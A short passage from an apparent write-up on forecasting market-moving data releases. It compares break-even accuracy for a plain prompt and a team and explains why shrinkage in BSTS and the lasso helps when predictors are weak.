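At these average sizes, the plain prompt would have to be right 89 percent of the time to break even, and the team 60 percent. The team was right only 54 percent of the time, so its positive score must come from being right on the releases that mattered most to the stock market, or from luck over two months. The same arithmetic explains why the shrinkage in BSTS and the lasso helps: a small coefficient does little harm when the predictor is useless, while a large one helps only if the predictor is right most of the time.
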